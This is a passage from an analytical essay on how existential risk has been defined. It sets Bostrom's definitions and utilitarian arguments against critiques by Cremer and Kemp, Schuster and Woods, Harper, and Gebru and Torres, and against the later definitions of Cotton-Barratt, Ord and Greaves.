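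The argument assumes that the future lives would be worth living and that their value adds up. Bostrom didn't think it required utilitarianism in the narrow sense. Someone who values friendship, good character or beauty can reach the same conclusion, if twice as many good lives are about twice as valuable and lives don't count for much less because they come later. He thought the argument could still hold with some discounting of the future, but that depends on how the future is discounted. At a constant rate of 1% a year, delaying everything by one year reduces its present value by about 1%. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of only about a year.

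The lower figure depends little on transhumanist ideas. People would have to travel to other stars, but they could have ordinary bodies, minds and lifespans.

Transhumanist hopes matter more in the part of the paper where Bostrom sets aside total utilitarianism. He considered a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who wants to benefit people who exist or will exist anyway and sees no loss when someone is never born. On this view, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life in total. That is a terrible loss, but Bostrom thought it comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. He then argued that everyone should accept at least a 1% chance that medicine will let some people now alive survive to enjoy the settlement of space, perhaps for billions of subjective years. If so, present people would lose far more than an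 average of 40 years each through extinction.

Bostrom wrote that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed in developing technology, whereas a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before they can benefit from it. Transhumanist hopes can therefore give someone who cares mainly about present people a reason to accept more existential risk.

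### Values in the definition

Two researchers from the field's best-known institutes, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge, criticised these values in detail in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They called the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which in their account combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to have the best effects on the far future. They don't claim that every writer in the field holds all three views. They use the label broadly, as people use "capitalism" to describe countries with quite different economies.

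Cremer and Kemp object that the beliefs behind the techno-utopian approach determine what counts as a risk before anyone has measured anything. The approach puts a billion years of sustainable, fair human life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They expect many people to find this unintuitive.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share these beliefs. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results, and only some of those are total utilitarians. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 responses, 90% from men. In the revised version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the field has already influenced a report by the UN Secretary-General, and that billionaires and millionaires provide much of its money.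 They accept that an unusual moral view may be correct, but they worry that if a small group has the wrong values and governments take its advice, everybody will have to live with the results.

Two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad or equally likely, just as a broken arm and a heart attack are both medical emergencies. In 2002, Bostrom classed both crunches and sudden extinction as existential risks, but he thought crunches much less probable and advised readers not to let them "play a dominant role in our thinking at this point".

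But his rule Maxipok, which tells people to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster, does treat these outcomes alike. Someone who followed it strictly would rather cut the chance of peaceful stagnation by two percentage points than that of extinction by one. Cremer and Kemp's objection is right about that rule. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb, which makes the problem less serious, but he gave no other rule for choosing between kinds of existential disaster.

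The three beliefs Cremer and Kemp discuss also fit Bostrom's early papers unevenly. The 2002 paper is openly transhumanist. Cremer and Kemp understate this by describing the original definition in terms of "technological maturity", a phrase Bostrom adopted later. He had originally written about posthumanity. But he didn't commit himself to total utilitarianism in that paper. He said that whether a desirable future had to include the people alive today involved "a profound axiological problem" (a problem about what is valuable), and he left the question open. His total utilitarian calculation came in 2003, and it doesn't depend on humans being enhanced.

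Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and the ethics of different kinds of society. That is easy when someone is calculating how much soot a burning city produces, but harder when a foundation has to choose between funding research on soot and on superintelligence, because that choice depends on which outcomes are worst. They suggest that the public should help decide, through surveys and organised deliberation. They report that in early surveys, people's answers about extinction and future lives depended heavily on context and how the questions were worded. Deliberation would give the decision more legitimacy, but participants may disagree about future generations as much as philosophers do.

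### Genocide and other vast harms

Two humanities scholars, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, object that Bostrom's definition leaves too much out. In "Endgame Philosophy", the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), they say he set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high". On his grid of risks, genocide is "local" and a conventional world war is "endurable". He wrote that even the worst of the wars, plagues and accidents he listed were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. In 2013 he published a graph of world population and remarked that two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it. Schuster and Woods find this callous, and think it comes dangerously close to excusing the suffering of oppressed peoples because humanity as a whole survived.

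Bostrom anticipated some of this. He wrote that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or minor. He also put genocide in the "terminal" column of his grid, alongside existential risk, and gave the destruction of several Native American nations as an example. He regarded genocide as just as final as extinction for the people who suffer it, and distinguished the two by the number of people affected.

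The remark about ripples is harder to defend. Bostrom claimed that past disasters had not significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, a number that is insignificant only when compared with the total for everyone who has lived or might live. He could have left out this comparison and said only that earlier disasters did not permanently change humanity's prospects, and his definition would have been the same.

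Schuster and Woods make a better argument from Bostrom's own definition. People who commit genocide try to eliminate a way of being human for ever. If humanity's potential includes the different ways people could live, every genocide permanently reduces it. Bostrom would reply that the loss has to be drastic for humanity as a whole. But someone who thinks much of the future's value lies in its variety could answer that destroying enough peoples would be drastic. Bostrom himself allowed in 2003 that diversity might be one component of what is good. So someone who values cultures differently from how Bostrom did can use his definition to express part of Schuster and Woods's complaint.

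An event can qualify as an existential catastrophe even if people survive it, so they overstate their case when they say otherwise. The disasters Bostrom called crunches leave survivors, as do many of those he called shrieks. A world government that permanently enslaved most of humanity would qualify even if the population kept growing.

Schuster and Woods also accuse the field of ignoring what others know about surviving catastrophe. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured many of the things others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. Bostrom had compared the number of papers on human extinction with the number on dung beetles to show how neglected extinction was. When Schuster and Woods ran a similar search in March 2020, they found 100 papers on "human extinction" and 7,166 on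 "genocide". Bostrom could reasonably say this shows that extinction is still the more neglected subject, but anyone who wants to know how societies behave during collapse also has thousands of papers to learn from.

### Eugenics and the 1996 email

Thomas Moynihan's 424-page history of the idea of human extinction does not contain the word "eugenics". Harper (2021), who teaches environmental studies, reviewed the book in *Elites Against Extinction* and considered the omission intentional. Harper described interwar British writers who feared that civilisation or the human species would decline unless people controlled who had children. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which growing babies outside the womb had saved civilisation from the higher birth rate of its "less desirable members". Julian Huxley, who later coined the word "transhumanism", warned in a 1936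 lecture that without eugenics humanity would gradually destroy itself.

Harper called the aim of preventing extinction laudable, did not think today's researchers were part of a conspiracy, and thought Torres had exaggerated in writing that Bostrom's philosophy contained every ingredient for a genocidal catastrophe. He also noted that Huxley had publicly opposed the Nazi programme. But he wanted researchers to acknowledge that people with noble aims had once used the survival of the species to justify terrible policies.

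Eugenics is only one source of the modern concern with extinction, and many people reached the subject in other ways. Carl Sagan came to it through the climate and Jonathan Schell through nuclear weapons, and neither relied on eugenic ideas. Harper's history matters where the eugenic worry about breeding returns, as it does in the 2002 paper.

Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, which make inherited qualities worse, among the possible causes of a crunch. He suggested that advanced society might depend on enough people being intellectually talented, and that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children. Over a long time, humans might evolve into a less intelligent and more fertile species. He then gave reasons to doubt that this would matter. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, although researchers hadn't settled whether real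 abilities had risen too. Parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence, health and long life. Natural evolution is also so slow that other developments would probably overtake it.

Bostrom didn't propose any controls on reproduction in the passage, and he clearly thought the danger was remote. But he didn't ask whether schooling or poverty might explain the differences in achievement, and one of his reassurances was that people would alter their children's genes. Readers who know the history that Harper describes have good reason to dislike the passage. But the rest of the paper, including his definition, his other causes of crunches and his policy advice, doesn't rely on it.

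Bostrom's 1996 email to the Extropians is more offensive. Gault and Pearson (2023) reported in *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* that he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, said that he liked the sentence and thought it true, and used a racial slur. The email was part of a discussion about offensive ways of communicating.

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published *Apology for an Old Email*, in which he completely repudiated the message and said it had not represented his views even when he wrote it. He said he had apologised at the time, within 24 hours. He took no position on whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, leaving that debate to people with more relevant knowledge. He also said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, but favoured wide choice for parents, including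 some genetic enhancement. He later added a quotation from Oxford's investigation, which concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

The email is evidence about Bostrom and what people could post on an unmoderated list. It has no bearing on whether an engineered virus could kill everyone, or on whether that would be worse than other disasters. His view of parental choice is more relevant, because it is part of the transhumanist hope for better kinds of people. Someone who opposes state eugenics can still share Habermas's objections to genetic engineering, and will then not regard a future without enhancement as a loss.

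### Transhumanism under other names

Some critics think that later movements kept the transhumanist programme and changed its name. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. On this account, before transhumanists turned to safety, they had begun to present their technologies as a humanitarian cause that would save lives.

Gleiberman has some good evidence. In 2002 James Hughes, a leading member of the World Transhumanist Association, advised transhumanists to support government action on safety and fair access to new technology if they wanted to win over the public. That year the Singularity Institute told potential donors that the Singularity was the most effective way to use a given amount of money for the good of the greatest number of people. The anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey argued in 2006 that curing ageing would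 add more healthy years to people's lives than feeding the starving. Transhumanists were talking about the most effective use of charity several years before effective altruism had a name.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Emile Torres made a wider version of the argument in 2024. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements share members and ideals, and that the ideals descend from twentieth-century eugenics and help explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence.

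The people and ideas do overlap, but this is weak evidence that anyone was hiding anything. Bostrom published his definition in a transhumanist journal and used the word "posthuman" throughout the paper. Members of a movement can also change its emphasis because they have changed their minds, as Yudkowsky did. The seven names in the acronym cover people who disagree about important questions. A libertarian Extropian who wants no limits on technology may have read the same books as an effective altruist who wants strict regulation of artificial intelligence.

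Gleiberman also portrays transhumanists as regarding any delay in creating these technologies as a catastrophic waste of future lives, citing *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom concluded nearly the opposite there. He would have accepted a delay of ten million years for a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk. Gleiberman quotes that conclusion later but describes faster progress and lower risk as seemingly incongruent aims. A total utilitarian would put safety first. A critic could reply that this priority makes little difference to someone who thinks a new technology will itself make the world safer, which was Bostrom's reason in 2002 for wanting superintelligence early.

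Even proof of a hidden motive would not settle whether the risks are real. A company that sells smoke alarms has a reason to exaggerate the danger of fire, but you would still need an inspection to find out whether your wiring is dangerous.

### Definitions that leave the values open

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, both then at Bostrom's institute, tried to improve his definition for a different reason. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), they imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. This looks like an existential catastrophe. But if people do escape, they have not lost their potential permanently, so under Bostrom's definition it was never an existential catastrophe.

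Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Suppose a free future is worth 100 and permanent tyranny is worth nothing. If a tyrannical regime takes power but leaves a 10% chance of escape, the expected value falls from 100 to 10, which is a catastrophe whatever happens later. If the chance of escape then disappears, humanity loses the remaining 10, which is a second catastrophe. If people escape instead, the expected value rises again. They called a large rise like this an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better, and the chance of one "existential hope".

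They used "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world. A transhumanist, a Christian and an environmentalist can therefore all use the definition, although they will disagree about which events it covers. Cremer and Kemp see the definition as very similar to Bostrom's but more abstract.

An example shows why they might be right. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a posthuman future worth a million, and a 99% chance of an ordinary good future worth 100. The expected value is 10,099, and the posthuman future accounts for 10,000 of it. If a world government permanently banned human enhancement and made the ordinary future certain, 99% of the expected value would disappear. The ban would count as an existential catastrophe, even though there was a 99% chance that the posthuman future would never have happened anyway. If the posthuman future were worth only 200, the same ban would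 reduce the expected value by about 1%, which is far from an existential catastrophe. The formula is the same in both cases, so the disagreement is entirely about how much the posthuman future is worth.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe more simply, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's definition, since Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord also offered reasons to care about existential risk that do not come from utilitarianism, such as obligations between generations and the virtues a civilisation ought to have. Cremer and Kemp accept these as reasons to worry about extinction, but not as support for strong longtermism. That seems right, but the study of existential risk does not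 require strong longtermism, since a person who feels obliged to hand the world on to the next generation has a reason to prevent a nuclear war.

Greaves concluded that a workable definition in terms of "potential" amounts to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition in terms of expected value. Two other readings of the word run into problems. If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapse would destroy none of it, because the best future would remain possible. If potential means how well things would go if humanity followed the best course of action, the definition would miss many of the disasters people fear, which are disasters precisely because people would not behave well.

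Greaves also considered avoiding values by defining existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. She found this too narrow because it leaves out permanent tyranny and a collapse with no recovery. The definition also isn't entirely neutral in practice. It wouldn't count the replacement of every human being by conscious machines as a catastrophe, and Greaves says that such a replacement need not be one from an impartial point of view. Moravec would have agreed with her, but many people who are attached to their own species would not.

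Greaves acknowledges that whether extinction is very bad depends on disputed questions. Total utilitarians think it is, while the implications of person-affecting views are less clear. Someone who gives much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or who thinks humans do more harm to animals than good to one another, might not regret extinction. She expects even these people to want a term for some of the other outcomes the concept covers, such as permanent global dictatorship.

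One of Greaves's examples bears on Schuster and Woods's complaint. A sadist creates more people in this century than anyone expects to live after 2200, tortures them, and then dies, and the world returns to normal. If value can be negative, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, although humanity recovers completely. The definition by expected value can therefore include a temporary horror if it is large enough. Greaves suggests that researchers might add a condition of permanence to exclude such cases, because they are unrealistic. Schuster and Woods would presumably prefer to leave that condition out.

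### Starting from present people or from vulnerability

Spending to prevent extinction can also be justified by counting only people who are alive now, without mentioning posthumans or distant galaxies. About eight billion people would die if humanity went extinct next year. A programme that cut the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation. If it cost $40 billion, that would be $5,000 per life, far less than rich countries routinely spend to save a life through medicine or road safety.

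The drawback of this approach is that it no longer treats extinction as a special kind of disaster. For someone who counts only present people, the loss of the last 1% of humanity in Parfit's comparison is another 80 million deaths, a small addition to the nearly eight billion before them.

The table applies three approaches to the same four outcomes. The middle column counts future people but gives posthuman lives no extra value.

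| Outcome | Bostrom's 2002 definition | Expected value, with no extra value for posthumans | Present people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone next year | Existential | Existential | Eight billion deaths |
| A cruel world government lasts for ever | Existential | Existential | Bad for as long as people now alive have to live under it |
| Humanity lives peacefully for a billion years with today's technology | Existential | Depends on the value of settling space | Little loss, apart from cures that nobody discovers |
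| A war kills two billion people and the rest recover | Not existential | Not existential | A quarter as many deaths as extinction |

In these examples, the concept depends much more on caring about future people than on wanting them to be posthuman. If we give posthumans no special value, only the verdict on peaceful stagnation, one of the four, is in doubt, but leaving out future people changes how we measure the harm in every row.

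Other researchers have focused on what makes humanity easy to harm rather than on what it might lose. Cremer and Kemp describe two examples from 2018. Liu and colleagues divided a global risk into the hazard, people's exposure to it, and their vulnerability. In a very large volcanic eruption, for instance, the hazard is the ash and gas that dim the sun. People are exposed because they depend on harvests that need sunlight, and vulnerable because they have stored too little food. Nobody can stop the eruption, but governments can build up food stores. Avin and colleagues classified risks by the critical system under threat, the way the harm spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. Their classification makes it easier to see when two very different hazards would do damage in the same way.

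A researcher can do all this work without any opinion about posthumans. But neither framework contains a new definition of existential risk, as Cremer and Kemp point out, so anyone who uses them still has to decide how bad an outcome must be to belong to the field. The frameworks had also attracted much less attention than the work they might replace. When Cremer and Kemp checked in May 2021, other authors had cited Liu and colleagues' paper 24 times, and Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 a combined 1,046 times.
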